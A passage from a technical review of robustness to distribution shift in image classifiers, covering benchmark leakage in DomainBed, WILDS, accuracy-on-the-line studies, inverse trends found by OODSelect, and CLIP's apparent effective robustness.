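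The other main finding concerns how to choose among the 20 settings. Researchers usually set aside some images from the training domains and pick the network that does best on them. If they instead pick the network that does best on images from the test domain, they use information they are not supposed to have.

| Method | Average, settings chosen on training domains | Average, settings chosen on test domain | Colored MNIST, chosen on training domains | Colored MNIST, chosen on test domain |
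|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 67.0% | 68.9% | 52.0% | 58.5% |
| CORAL | 67.2% | 69.1% | 51.7% | 57.6% |
| IRM | 66.0% | 69.2% | 51.8% | 70.2% |
| Group DRO | 65.5% | 68.4% | 52.0% | 61.2% |

Using test-domain images to choose settings raises the accuracy of standard training by about two points and that of IRM by about three. If a paper compared IRM's resulting 69.2% with the 67.0% of a baseline tuned without those images, IRM would seem two points better, although it is one point worse when both are tuned without them. Most of IRM's increase comes from Colored MNIST, an artificial dataset in which the link between a digit's color and its label changes between domains. Some of IRM's settings evidently suppress the color shortcut, but those settings can't be identified from training-domain images. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore regard a method as incomplete unless it comes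 with a rule for choosing its settings.

They also doubted that some of the datasets were worth solving. For someone who needs to classify cartoons, labeling a few is easier than inventing a method that learns about them from photographs. A later objection is that few such benchmarks contain shifts that make shortcuts harmful.

### Shifts from real applications

Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) built *WILDS* to address the shortage of realistic tests. Six of its ten datasets consist of images. In iWildCam, for example, models learn to identify animals in photos from some camera traps and are tested on photos from others. Camelyon17 has tissue slides from five hospitals, and models must detect tumors in slides from a hospital that supplied no training data. In FMoW, models classify land use in satellite images taken in later years than the training images, and the score is their accuracy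 in the region where they do worst.

A model may score low on new data just because the data is harder, rather than because of the shift. Wheat grows more densely in some regions, for example, and crowded heads are harder to count wherever the training pictures came from. Where possible, Koh and colleagues therefore kept the test images fixed and compared a model trained without the test domains with one trained on a mixture that included them. The second model's higher score shows that the images aren't too hard.

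They did this for FMoW and for RxRx1, a set of cell images from different laboratory batches. For iWildCam and Camelyon17, the comparison column below instead shows results on new images from the training cameras and hospitals. The iWildCam score is macro F1, which gives rare and common species equal weight.

| Dataset | Standard training, comparison without the shift | Standard training, shifted | CORAL, shifted | IRM, shifted | Group DRO, shifted |
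|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam (macro F1) | 47.0 | 31.0 | 32.8 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
| Camelyon17 (accuracy) | 93.2% | 70.3% | 59.5% | 64.2% | 68.4% |
| RxRx1 (accuracy) | 39.8% | 29.9% | 28.4% | 8.2% | 23.0% |
| FMoW (worst region) | 48.6% | 32.3% | 31.7% | 30.0% | 30.8% |

CORAL's small gain on iWildCam was the only improvement on any image dataset, and some of the drops in score were large. The robustness methods clearly helped only on a dataset of online comments, where Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy (accuracy on the subgroup where a model does worst) from 56.0% to 70.0%.

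The performance drops reported in WILDS are real, but Koh and colleagues selected datasets with large drops. They left out several others, including one on recognizing objects in images taken from cars in different places, because the shift barely lowered performance. WILDS therefore can't show how often real changes of place or time cause large drops.

### Leaks from pretraining and repeated testing

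Most networks in DomainBed had already learned from ImageNet's labeled photographs before training on the domains, so the supposedly unseen domain is more familiar to them if it also consists of photographs. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested how much of the score came from ImageNet by comparing ordinary fine-tuning, which adjusts the whole network, with linear probing, which keeps the pretrained features and trains only the last layer.

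Fine-tuning did not consistently beat linear probing, which leaves the pretrained features fixed. It should have won easily if models succeeded on a new domain mainly because of what they had learned from the training domains. On Office-Home, a dataset of everyday objects in four styles, linear probing averaged 67.9% and fine-tuning 65.5%. On PACS, which has four styles of picture, the two were about equal when the test domain was photographs. When it was sketches, which look much less like ImageNet, linear probing got 45.9% and fine-tuning 77.1%. Fine-tuning also won on Office-Home, by 57.3% to 43.4%, when the features were learned from ImageNet's images without their labels.

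Fine-tuning can also damage good features, so better results from linear probing don't prove that information has leaked. But linear probing generally did best where the test images looked most like ImageNet, which fits the leakage explanation well. Every method in DomainBed started from the same weights, so pretraining doesn't unfairly favor any of them. But it does let a method score well by preserving what the network learned from ImageNet, without learning anything useful from the variety of training domains.

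Yu and colleagues also argue that DomainBed's rules let researchers tune on the test data, because they can narrow the range of settings in advance using results they have already seen. They propose testing each trained model on several unseen domains at once, since settings that suit one domain may not suit the others. With three test domains instead of one, the benefit of choosing settings on test data fell by 35% to 79%. When they reran ten methods with different pretraining and several test domains, the methods' ranking changed.

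### Several shifts at once

Benchmarks usually test one kind of change at a time, but images from a new camera trap may have both an unfamiliar background and a different mix of species. In *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025) tested 26 methods on such combinations, using 168 pairs of training and test data and more than 100,000 models. Their datasets had labels for several attributes, so they could, for instance, make an object's color predict its shape in training while also leaving out some background colors.

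Combined shifts were usually harder than single ones, but the difficulties didn't add up. When one shift was much harder than the others, it largely determined the result. Simple augmentations such as AugMix did best overall, ahead of methods designed for particular shifts. Methods that helped with one type of shift also tended to help with the rest.

That last result could reflect either general robustness or higher accuracy everywhere, because Jeon and colleagues report gains as the change in accuracy on the shifted data compared with a ResNet-18, without subtracting the change that each model's ordinary accuracy would predict. Their results are a useful guide to what works on these data, but they don't show which methods have effective robustness.

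### Generative classifiers

An ordinary classifier learns *p*(*y* | *x*), the probability of each label given the image, and can stop improving once a shortcut gives it the right answers. A generative classifier learns *p*(*x* | *y*), which says how likely each possible image is for a given label, and then applies Bayes' rule:

*p*(*y* | *x*) ∝ *p*(*x* | *y*) · *p*(*y*).

To do this well, it has to learn about the whole image, including the object. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, built such classifiers from diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise. To classify a test image, they add noise to it, have the model predict that noise under each possible label, and choose the label with the smallest error. They trained every model from scratch and chose settings using in-distribution data, so their results avoid both leaks that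 Yu and colleagues describe.

The table includes three of their four image tests, along with FMoW. Waterbirds shows birds on land or water backgrounds that usually match the species' habitat. In CelebA, the task is to tell whether someone is blond, and very few of the blond people are men. The shifted score is worst-group accuracy for Waterbirds and CelebA, accuracy at a new hospital for Camelyon17, and worst-region accuracy for FMoW.

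| Dataset | Standard training, in-distribution | Standard training, shifted | Generative, in-distribution | Generative, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8% | 32.2% | 96.8% | 79.4% |
| CelebA | 92.4% | 50.5% | 91.2% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon17 | 95.2% | 78.3% | 98.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW | 51.1% | 27.5% | 62.8% | 35.8% |

The generative classifier's largest gain in worst-group accuracy was 47 points, on Waterbirds, but it was also more accurate in-distribution and lay on the same trend as the ordinary models. The same was true on FMoW. It was clearly above the trend on CelebA and may also have been above it on Camelyon17, although results there vary a lot between training runs. On CelebA, however, an ordinary classifier trained on equal numbers of blond and non-blond people performed similarly with less compute. Its worst-group accuracy was 68.9%, compared with 69.4% for the generative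 classifier, and its in-distribution accuracy was 94.1%, compared with 91.2%.

Li and colleagues describe generative classifiers as the first algorithmic approach to show effective robustness, which overlooks the results of Taori and colleagues for DeepAugment with AugMix on ImageNet-R. Generative classifiers do have the advantage that nobody needs to guess the kind of shift in advance.

The diffusion models were also much larger than the ordinary classifiers, with 395 million parameters compared with 26 million for a ResNet-50. Larger ResNets did no better on Waterbirds, but none had close to 395 million parameters. In a better-controlled comparison, on the online comments from WILDS, the two classifiers had the same architecture and size. The generative one raised worst-group accuracy from 35.7% to 61.4%, while average accuracy fell from 91.4% to 79.8%. This is a real gain in robustness,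 but anyone whose data contain few comments from the worst group would get lower accuracy overall.

A small simulation by Li and colleagues suggests when the approach should work. They trained two linear classifiers, one generative and one ordinary, on data with a true feature, a shortcut that was right 90% of the time, and many noise features. When the true feature varied little within each class, the generative classifier put almost no weight on the shortcut after as few as 16 examples, while the ordinary one needed thousands. When the true feature was four times as variable, the generative classifier did consistently worse than the ordinary one, both in-distribution and on the minority group. The generative classifier favors the features that are most consistent within a class, so it avoids a background shortcut only if the object is more consistent than the background.

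The amount of computation required is another obstacle. The diffusion model has to process several noisy copies of each image for every possible label, which would mean thousands of passes per photograph on ImageNet. Li and colleagues say this much computation is currently impractical.

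## Does higher accuracy on the usual test set show that shortcuts are harmless?

Most methods built for robustness did little better than standard training on new data, while gains in accuracy on the usual test set mostly carried over to new photographs. This suggests that researchers could simply raise in-distribution accuracy and expect accuracy under shift to rise with it. It also suggests that shortcuts do little damage, since models that rank highest because of shortcuts should fall in the rankings when the data change.

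### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested how widely the pattern holds by plotting shifted accuracy against in-distribution accuracy for more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbor classifiers and random forests to modern neural networks. They scaled both axes with the probit transform Φ⁻¹(*a*), the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, which maps an accuracy of 50% to 0, 84.1% to 1 and 97.7% to 2. Like the logit, it stretches the scale near 0% and 100%.

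On many pairs of datasets, the models lay very close to a straight line.

| Training data | Shifted test set | Models | Variation the line accounts for |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Replication of its test set | 1,060 | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10 (same classes, images from ImageNet) | 949 | 99.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Simulated fog | 790 | 99.0% |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 219 | 99.6% |
| FMoW satellite images | Later years, worst region | 162 | 98.4% |
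| iWildCam, after pretraining on ImageNet | New cameras | 66 | 88.1% |
| iWildCam, from scratch | New cameras | 63 | 53.6% |

In the CIFAR-10 experiments, changing a model's size or settings, training it for longer, or training it on as little as 1% of the data changed its accuracy but kept it on the same line. Miller and colleagues conjecture that, for shifts like the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet replications, a fixed curve predicts the accuracy of any model with standard training on the shifted test set to within one percentage point.

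Other shifts showed no such linear relationship between accuracy on the usual test set and accuracy on the shifted data. On the tumor slides of Camelyon17, models that scored 95% at familiar hospitals scored anywhere from 50%, which is chance, to 95% at the new one. Averaging each model over ten training runs didn't remove this spread. When Miller and colleagues added random noise to CIFAR-10 images, a linear fit accounted for only 44% of the variation in accuracy.

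### Why the points line up

Recht and colleagues suggested a simple explanation in their CIFAR-10 study. Suppose a test set mixes easy and hard images, and accuracy on the hard ones is a linear function of accuracy on the easy ones. Accuracy on a new test set with a different mix is then a linear function of accuracy on the old one. They offered this as an illustration, since real test sets contain many more than two kinds of image.

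Mania and Sra (2020), in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, attribute the linear trend to the similarity of the models. Suppose three models are right on 60%, 70% and 80% of images, and each gets everything right that a weaker one does. Then all three are right on 60% of the images, only the better two on another 10%, only the best on a further 10%, and none on the remaining 20%. A shift changes how common each kind of image is. If the two 10% groups grow or shrink in similar proportion, the three new accuracies stay nearly on a line. In Mania and Sra's extreme example, the first three groups become 50%, 40% and 0% of the images. The models then score 50%, 90% and 90%, which puts the middle one 20 points above the line through the other two.

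Real models come close to the assumed ordering, in which a stronger model is right wherever a weaker one is. Mania and Sra compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs. In every pair, the weaker model was right and the stronger one wrong on fewer than 9% of images, and in most pairs on fewer than 5%. They also measured how much the frequencies of different patterns of right and wrong answers changed between ImageNet and ImageNetV2. With changes of that size, the middle model of a perfectly ordered trio could stray from the line by at most 5.5 points. Real models stray much less, so the argument explains why there is a rough line but not why it is so precise.

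If stronger models relied on a shortcut more than weaker models do, a dataset where the shortcut fails would change the models' ranking by accuracy, because it would contain many images that only the weaker models get right. The linear relationship between ImageNet and ImageNetV2 accuracy suggests that such images are rare in ImageNetV2, but they could be common in other data.

Miller and colleagues give another explanation, for linear classifiers. Let the label *y* be +1 or −1, and let the images of each class be normally distributed around *y***μ** with standard deviation σ in each of *d* dimensions. A classifier that answers with the sign of **θ**·**x**, where **θ** has length 1, has an accuracy of Φ(**θ**·**μ**/σ). Now suppose the shift replaces **μ** with α**μ** + β**Δ**, where **Δ** is a random direction, and σ with γσ. Then

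Φ⁻¹(acc₂) = (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(acc₁) + (β/γσ) · (**θ**·**Δ**).

The first term is a straight line. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any fixed **θ**, so **θ**·**Δ** is about 1/√*d* and the second term is close to zero. If α is 0.7 and γ is 1, for example, every model with 97.7% accuracy falls to about 91.9%, and every model with 84.1% to about 75.8%.

This depends on **Δ** being unrelated to what the model has learned. A shortcut is something the model has learned, so the result doesn't cover a shift that reverses one. Miller and colleagues point out other exceptions, including shifts that change the shape of the distribution. To test this, they gave the noise they added to CIFAR-10 the same pattern of correlations between pixels as the images, and the variation explained by the line rose from 44% to 93%.

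### The optimistic reading

On an optimistic reading of these results, better in-distribution accuracy is also progress under distribution shift, so someone who expects a shift like those in the table can pick the model with the highest in-distribution accuracy. In 2022, Wenzel and colleagues fine-tuned ImageNet models on a range of datasets. They found no clear trend on some datasets, but reported never seeing the more accurate models overfit to spurious features that fail to generalize.

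Miller and colleagues say researchers shouldn't work only on in-distribution accuracy, because under some shifts it has no linear relationship with out-of-distribution accuracy. Even where the relationship holds, they say, other methods might achieve higher out-of-distribution accuracy than it predicts.

Even a perfect line doesn't show that shortcuts are harmless, because models that all rely on the same shortcut can all lose accuracy and still line up. An experiment by Miller and colleagues suggests that something like this happens on CIFAR-10. They tested ImageNet models that had never trained on CIFAR-10, which classified its images by choosing among the matching ImageNet classes. These models formed a different line, closer to equal accuracy on the old test set and its replication. Part of the usual drop therefore seems to come from learning patterns specific to CIFAR-10, even though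 the line for models trained on CIFAR-10 is almost perfect.

### Trends that fall or bend

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, looked for cases where accuracy on shifted data falls as in-distribution accuracy rises. They took ten networks that the WILDS team had trained on Camelyon17 with different random seeds. For each network, they retrained only the last layer 100 times, using ten seeds and between one and ten passes over the data. For nearly every network, longer retraining slightly raised accuracy at the hospitals in the training data and lowered it at the new hospital.

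The differences in in-distribution accuracy were tiny, so Teney and colleagues also trained last layers in groups of 24, with a penalty when two members of a group responded to the same features. These classifiers covered a wider range of accuracies. As in-distribution accuracy increased, accuracy on the shifted data rose up to a point and then fell.

Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed this inverse trend because of the models they compared. When Teney and colleagues kept only the classifiers retrained for ten passes and plotted all ten networks together, the downward trends disappeared. The points instead formed a vertical band, with similar in-distribution scores and very different shifted ones, like one that Wenzel and colleagues had found. Inverse trends also appeared to varying degrees on four of five other datasets, this time with ordinary training methods. On Waterbirds,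 for instance, in-distribution and shifted accuracy peaked at different points in training.

These results are a good reason not to use in-distribution accuracy alone to decide when to stop training. They are weaker evidence against leaderboard rankings, because on Camelyon17 the inverse trend appears among versions of the same network whose in-distribution scores barely differ.

Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy on the Curve*, studied what happens when the same kinds of image occur in different proportions. In one of their datasets, most cats are indoors and most dogs outdoors. Images that fit this pattern are the majority, and the others, such as cats outdoors, are the minority. They trained 500 models per dataset on data that were typically 90% majority and 10% minority, then tested them on an even mix. If *M* is a model's accuracy on the majority and *m* its accuracy on the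 minority,

in-distribution accuracy = 0.9*M* + 0.1*m*

shifted accuracy = 0.5*M* + 0.5*m*.

When Liang and colleagues plotted models' accuracy on the minority group against their accuracy on the majority group, the points formed a crescent instead of a line. The crescent curved more sharply on datasets with a spurious correlation, and strengthening the correlation in a controlled experiment increased the curvature. Over part of the range, models that did better on the majority consistently did worse on the minority.

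The two formulas show how an accuracy plot can hide a loss on the minority. Suppose a new model gains 1 point on the majority and loses 3 on the minority. Its in-distribution accuracy rises by 0.6 points and its shifted accuracy falls by 1, so the shifted test set reveals the problem. If it instead loses only half a point on the minority, both overall scores rise, and the loss appears only if we score the minority separately.

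The curve also affects a method that predicts accuracy on unlabeled shifted images by extrapolating from how often pairs of models agree on them. Liang and colleagues found that this method systematically overestimates accuracy when the training data contain spurious correlations.

### Wrong labels

Mislabeled training images can turn the correlation between in-distribution and shifted accuracy from positive to negative. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained small networks on a version of Colored MNIST, where the task was to say whether a digit is below 5. They changed some labels at random and trained each network until it reproduced every training label, including the wrong ones. The shifted test set had correct labels and a weaker link between color and label. In-distribution and shifted accuracy rose together when few training labels were wrong, but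 when many were wrong, the networks with higher in-distribution accuracy had lower accuracy on the shifted test set.

They found the same with more than 400 networks trained on satellite images, in a version of FMoW with an added link between region and label. When they corrupted labels with probability 0.5 and the networks memorized them all, networks with higher accuracy on the usual test set tended to have lower accuracy on shifted data. The trend was positive with clean labels, and weakly positive with corrupted labels when training stopped before memorization. The shortcut alone was therefore not enough to make the trend negative in these experiments.

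Sanyal and colleagues explain the reversal with a linear classifier. To fit a wrong label, the classifier has to use features irrelevant to the task. Suppose it gives each of *k* such features a weight of at least τ, and the shift moves them against the classifier by an average of γ, with larger-weight features counting more in the average. The score of a correctly classified image then falls by at least τγ*k* on average. If *k* is large enough, the drop exceeds the original score and the classifier gets the image wrong. Sanyal and colleagues proved that, if the features shift independently, the probability of a mistake approaches 1 exponentially as *k* grows.

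More training data doesn't necessarily improve robustness, because at a fixed rate of labeling mistakes, a larger training set contains more wrong labels to memorize. In one linear simulation with noisy labels, adding data raised in-distribution accuracy but lowered accuracy on shifted data.

It is unclear how much this matters for ordinary benchmarks. Corrupting labels with probability 0.5 produces a far higher error rate than the 12% of official labels that annotators recently judged wrong in ImageNet's validation set, and real labeling mistakes aren't random. The negative trend also appeared only when networks had memorized every wrong label, which stopping training early can prevent.

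### When a shifted test set can detect a shortcut

These exceptions don't explain why so many benchmarks do show a rising line. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to the benchmarks. It derives necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal that a model relies on spurious features, and shows that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold. A shifted test set with a clear line therefore can't be a good test for shortcuts, even if its makers intended it as one.

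*On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, an earlier workshop paper by three of the same researchers, gives such a condition in words. The link between the shortcut and the label must either reverse in the shifted data or become weak enough relative to its noise.

A simple case shows what "weak enough" means in symbols. Suppose each image has a core feature with mean *y*μ and a shortcut feature with mean *ym*, where *y* is again +1 or −1. Within each class the two features vary independently, with a standard deviation of 1. The shift changes only *m*, the strength of the shortcut. A classifier that uses the core feature alone has an accuracy of Φ(μ) on any of these data. A classifier that adds the shortcut with weight *w* > 0 has an accuracy of Φ((μ + *wm*)/√(1 + *w*²)). The shifted test set exposes the shortcut only if the second number is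 lower, which means

*m* < μ(√(1 + *w*²) − 1)/*w*.

The right-hand side is positive, so a reversed shortcut, with *m* below zero, always meets the condition. A weakened shortcut meets it only if *m* falls far enough. For example, if μ is 1 and *m* is 1 in the training data, the best weight there is *w* = 1, and the condition is met once *m* falls below 0.41.

| Strength of the shortcut (*m*) | Core feature only | Core feature and shortcut |
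|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (training data) | 84.1% | 92.1% |
| 0.6 | 84.1% | 87.1% |
| 0.2 | 84.1% | 80.2% |
| −0.5 (reversed) | 84.1% | 63.8% |

A test set with *m* = 0.6 partly breaks the shortcut, and the classifier that uses it loses 5 points. But that classifier still ranks first, so a researcher using this test set would conclude that the shortcut is worth having.

When Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues audited leading benchmarks, most still showed accuracy on the line. This helps explain why standard training did so well in DomainBed and similar comparisons, since removing a shortcut can't raise accuracy where the shortcut still helps. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) adds that subtle shifts like DomainBed's can also weaken the conditions that let a method learn to remove a shortcut. Those conditions are more favorable in datasets such as Colored MNIST, where the shortcut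 is simple and changes a lot. In the paper's Colored MNIST experiment, a network given only gray images beat standard training by 13 points with 500 training images and by 3 points with 2,000.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues recommend looking for real-world events that change correlations, such as a pandemic. In Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, Salaudeen objects to the assumption that standard training on very large datasets guarantees accuracy in deployment.

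The audit shows that most of these benchmarks are poor tests for shortcuts. It doesn't show that the models depend on shortcuts, since a clear line would also appear if the training data contained no strong shortcut. The lack of a line isn't enough to make a benchmark a good test either, because adding random noise to CIFAR-10 weakened the line without breaking any obvious shortcut.

### What an average can hide

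A shifted test set can also favor models that use a shortcut even when many of its images break that shortcut. Suppose model 1 is right on 80% of images where the shortcut holds and 60% of those where it fails. Model 2 relies on the shortcut more and scores 90% and 40%. As in the earlier comparison of models with and without context, the overall ranking depends on how often the shortcut holds, and model 2 has higher overall accuracy when fewer than a third of the images break it.

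| Images that break the shortcut | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 79.0% | 87.5% |
| 20% | 76.0% | 80.0% |
| 33.3% | 73.3% | 73.3% |
| 50% | 70.0% | 65.0% |

If the shortcut fails on 5% of in-distribution images and 20% of shifted images, model 2 is ahead on both test sets. A plot of many models like these would show accuracy on the line. But on the shifted images where the shortcut fails, model 2 is 20 points behind.

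If a benchmark labels the images where the shortcut fails, it is easy to check whether the shortcut is harmful. Most benchmarks have no such labels, and often nobody knows what the shortcut is.

### OODSelect

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, built a method called OODSelect to search for these images without labels for the shortcut. It needs only a table of which models classified which shifted images correctly. Let *Z*ᵢⱼ be 1 if model *i* is right on image *j* and 0 otherwise, and let *s*ⱼ be 1 if image *j* is in the chosen subset. For a subset of *S* images, model *i* has an accuracy of

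accᵢ(**s**) = (1/*S*) Σⱼ *Z*ᵢⱼ*s*ⱼ.

OODSelect looks for the subset of that size on which shifted accuracy is most negatively correlated with in-distribution accuracy, after a probit transform of both:

minimize corr(acc₁, acc(**s**)) subject to Σⱼ *s*ⱼ = *S*.

Trying every subset is impossible, so the method lets each *s*ⱼ take any value between 0 and 1 and optimizes the selection with gradient descent, adding a penalty λ(*S* − Σⱼ *s*ⱼ)² for deviating from the required size *S*.

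Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues trained up to 4,200 models per dataset, varying the architecture, pretraining and settings. They used 60% of the models to choose the images and 20% to pick the best selection. They computed the final correlations on the remaining 20%, and counted a correlation of −0.3 or lower as an inverse trend. The table gives the largest subset with such a trend in each dataset. The last column gives the rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the models.

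| Dataset | Models | Shifted images | Largest inverse subset | Correlation, all images | Correlation, subset | Rank correlation, subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 1,800 | 71,433 | 55,000 (77%) | 0.85 | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 944 | 146,722 | 60,000 (41%) | 0.80 | −0.62 | +0.28 |
| VLCS (everyday photographs) | 4,200 | 2,656 | 800 (30%) | 0.95 | −0.33 | −0.43 |
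| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 944 | 129,838 | 35,000 (27%) | 0.99 | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Terra Incognita | 2,980 | 6,122 | 1,500 (25%) | 0.89 | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| PACS (sketches) | 2,804 | 3,929 | 250 (6%) | 0.81 | −0.30 | +0.35 |

In a seventh dataset, of online comments, the inverse subset was about half of the shifted data.

In the most striking result, models learned to detect abnormalities from four collections of chest X-rays and were tested on a fifth. Models with higher in-distribution accuracy did better across all the test images, but tended to do worse on about three quarters of them. This can happen if they do much better on the rest. For example, a model that scores 2 points lower on 77% of the images and 20 points higher on the other 23% scores about 3 points higher overall. Correlations don't show how many points lower the more accurate models scored on the images where they did worse.

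Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues say that using rank correlations doesn't change their conclusions. This holds for the X-rays, where the rank correlation was −0.87 on a slightly smaller subset of 50,000 images, but not for the PACS subset or the largest subset from hospital 5, where it is positive. A few models with unusual scores may have produced the negative correlations reported for those two subsets. Rank correlation is also more relevant to a leaderboard, so the evidence that rankings reverse is strong for the X-rays, fairly good for VLCS and Terra Incognita, and weak for PACS.

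### Does the search find only what it looks for?

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues found that the negative correlations also appear in models that played no part in selecting the images. They offer this as a reply to the objection that anyone who searches tens of thousands of images for a subset with a negative correlation will probably find one. A subset that merely exploited the quirks of particular models wouldn't carry over to others. They also repeated the chest X-ray test with whole families of architecture kept apart, because similar architectures make similar mistakes. ResNets, for example, were used either to select the images or to test the result, but not both. The inverse trend weakened but didn't disappear.

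Two other ways of choosing images served as controls for OODSelect. Random subsets of the X-rays kept a strong positive correlation, about 0.84 for 55,000 images. The second control used the images that models most often misclassified, to test whether OODSelect was simply collecting hard or mislabeled ones. For 50,000 X-rays, the correlation was 0.80 on the most-misclassified images and −0.83 on OODSelect's. The smallest sets of most-misclassified images gave a correlation of zero, presumably because almost every model got them all wrong. For some sizes in between, this control gave a negative correlation, down to −0.44 on the X-rays, compared with −0.98 for OODSelect. Difficulty may therefore account for a little of the effect, but not most of it.

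Mania and Sra's argument gives another reason to take the large subsets seriously. If better models got everything right that weaker ones did, they would be at least as accurate on every subset, and no search could find an inverse trend. The better X-ray models must therefore get many images wrong that weaker ones get right. This needn't be because of a shortcut. A model that reports abnormalities more readily does better on sick patients and worse on healthy ones, so selecting mostly one group could reverse a ranking. But OODSelect didn't simply pick one group, since 39% of the selected X-rays showed no abnormality, compared with 38% of the full set.

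The replies therefore answer most of the objection for the X-rays, but they don't identify the shortcut. The tests used held-out models but the same images, so the results don't provide a rule for recognizing new images of the same kind. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues did find that some patient characteristics were more common in the X-ray subset, including a category of conditions affecting the lining of the lungs, which rose from 61% to 68%. For photographs, they asked AI models to describe how the selected images differed and got inconsistent answers, including "x-ray or radiographic" for the VLCS images, which show birds, cars, chairs, dogs and people.

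### Is a correlation spurious if it holds on average?

Another objection, which Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues associate with Wenzel and colleagues, is that a correlation isn't spurious if it helps on the shifted data as a whole. On this view, a model is right to use a correlation that raises its accuracy in new places, and the images where the correlation fails are the exceptions that any useful rule has.

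Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues argue that average accuracy is too narrow a measure of the harm from shortcuts. Some correlations, such as the one between occupation and gender, result from historical bias and appear almost everywhere. Natural training and test data will both contain them, so models that rely on them will seem to work well on new data while failing people who don't fit the pattern.

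As with the use of context, whether a shortcut is harmless depends on where the model will be used and whether its mistakes harm a particular group, such as patients with a particular condition. Mistakes on a set of images that nobody can describe are harder for a hospital to act on, because it can't tell which of its future patients belong to that set.

The claim about the benchmarks should also be limited to the datasets where the effect is strong. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues write in one version of their abstract that accuracy on the line is "often" an artifact of averaging over different kinds of image, but in the conference version they write that it "can be". The weaker wording fits the PACS result better.

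The inverse trends disappeared when Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues tested vision-language models zero-shot on the same subsets. Accuracy on the original in-distribution images correlated positively with accuracy on the selected ones in every case, from 0.62 on VLCS to 1.00 on Camelyon17. They warn against taking this as a sign of robustness. The models hadn't been trained specifically on either set, so both sets may have differed equally from their training data. Many of the datasets are also public, so the training data may have included images from both sets.

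## How should models trained on web-scale data be credited?

To measure effective robustness, researchers have to know which images resemble a model's training data. This was simple when nearly every model was trained on ImageNet, but it is much harder for a model trained on hundreds of millions of web images. ImageNet's test set is not an in-distribution test set for such a model, and the sketches and paintings in the shifted test sets may closely resemble its training images. The problem became pressing in 2021 with CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which appeared to be far more robust than any earlier model.

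### How CLIP works

In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) describe training CLIP at OpenAI on 400 million web images, each paired with its accompanying text. To cover many subjects, they searched for pairs whose text included one of 500,000 words and phrases, and took up to 20,000 pairs for each.

CLIP consists of two networks. One turns an image into a list of numbers, and the other turns a text into a list of the same length. Training adjusts both networks so that an image and its own text get similar lists. Each training step uses a batch of *N* = 32,768 pairs, which can be combined in *N*² ways, and only *N* of the combinations are real pairs. If *s*ᵢⱼ is the similarity between image *i* and text *j*, the penalty for image *i* is

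−ln[exp(*c* · *s*ᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*c* · *s*ᵢⱼ)],

where *c* is a scaling factor that is also learned. The penalty is small when the image matches its own text much better than it matches the other 32,767. A second penalty does the same for each text across all the images, and training minimizes the average of the two.

Training CLIP doesn't require class labels. To classify a photograph zero-shot, it encodes a phrase such as "a photo of a dog" for every class and picks the phrase most similar to the image. On ImageNet, this was as accurate as the original ResNet-50, without using any of the 1.28 million images ResNet-50 was trained on.

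### Far above the line

Radford and colleagues tested CLIP on the seven natural shifts in Taori and colleagues' testbed, where a ResNet-101 makes five times as many mistakes as on ImageNet. The zero-shot CLIP models were far above the baseline and reduced the gap between ImageNet accuracy and shifted accuracy by up to 75%. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) also puts OpenAI's models well above the baseline on the average of five natural shifts. CLIP's results looked like a breakthrough because even the best earlier models had been only about two points above the baseline on ImageNetV2. But the improvement was mostly limited to natural shifts. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found that CLIP generally did no better than standard models on the paper's other robustness tests.

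Radford and colleagues suggested that a zero-shot model can't exploit correlations specific to ImageNet because it never trained on ImageNet, though it can still exploit any that ImageNet shares with the web data. To test the effect of training on ImageNet, they kept CLIP's image features and fitted a simple classifier to them using ImageNet's training set. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, an improvement that had taken the field about three years, but average accuracy on the shifted test sets fell slightly. Accuracy rose on ImageNetV2, which closely copies ImageNet's procedure, but fell by 4.7 points on ImageNet-R and 3.8 on ObjectNet.

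The adapted model lost most of its effective robustness, although it was nearly as accurate on the shifted images as before. Its effective robustness fell mainly because the baseline predicts higher accuracy on shifted images for a model with 85% ImageNet accuracy than for one with 76%. A zero-shot model may therefore look robust partly because its ImageNet accuracy understates what it can do.

### Which part of the recipe mattered?

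CLIP differed from earlier models in several ways. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) tested five possible causes of its robustness: the size of the training set, the kind of images in it, the use of text in training, the use of text prompts in testing, and the contrastive loss, which compares matching image-text pairs with mismatched ones.

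Earlier experiments ruled out dataset size as an explanation for effective robustness, because training on random subsets of the same data changed a model's accuracy but not its effective robustness.

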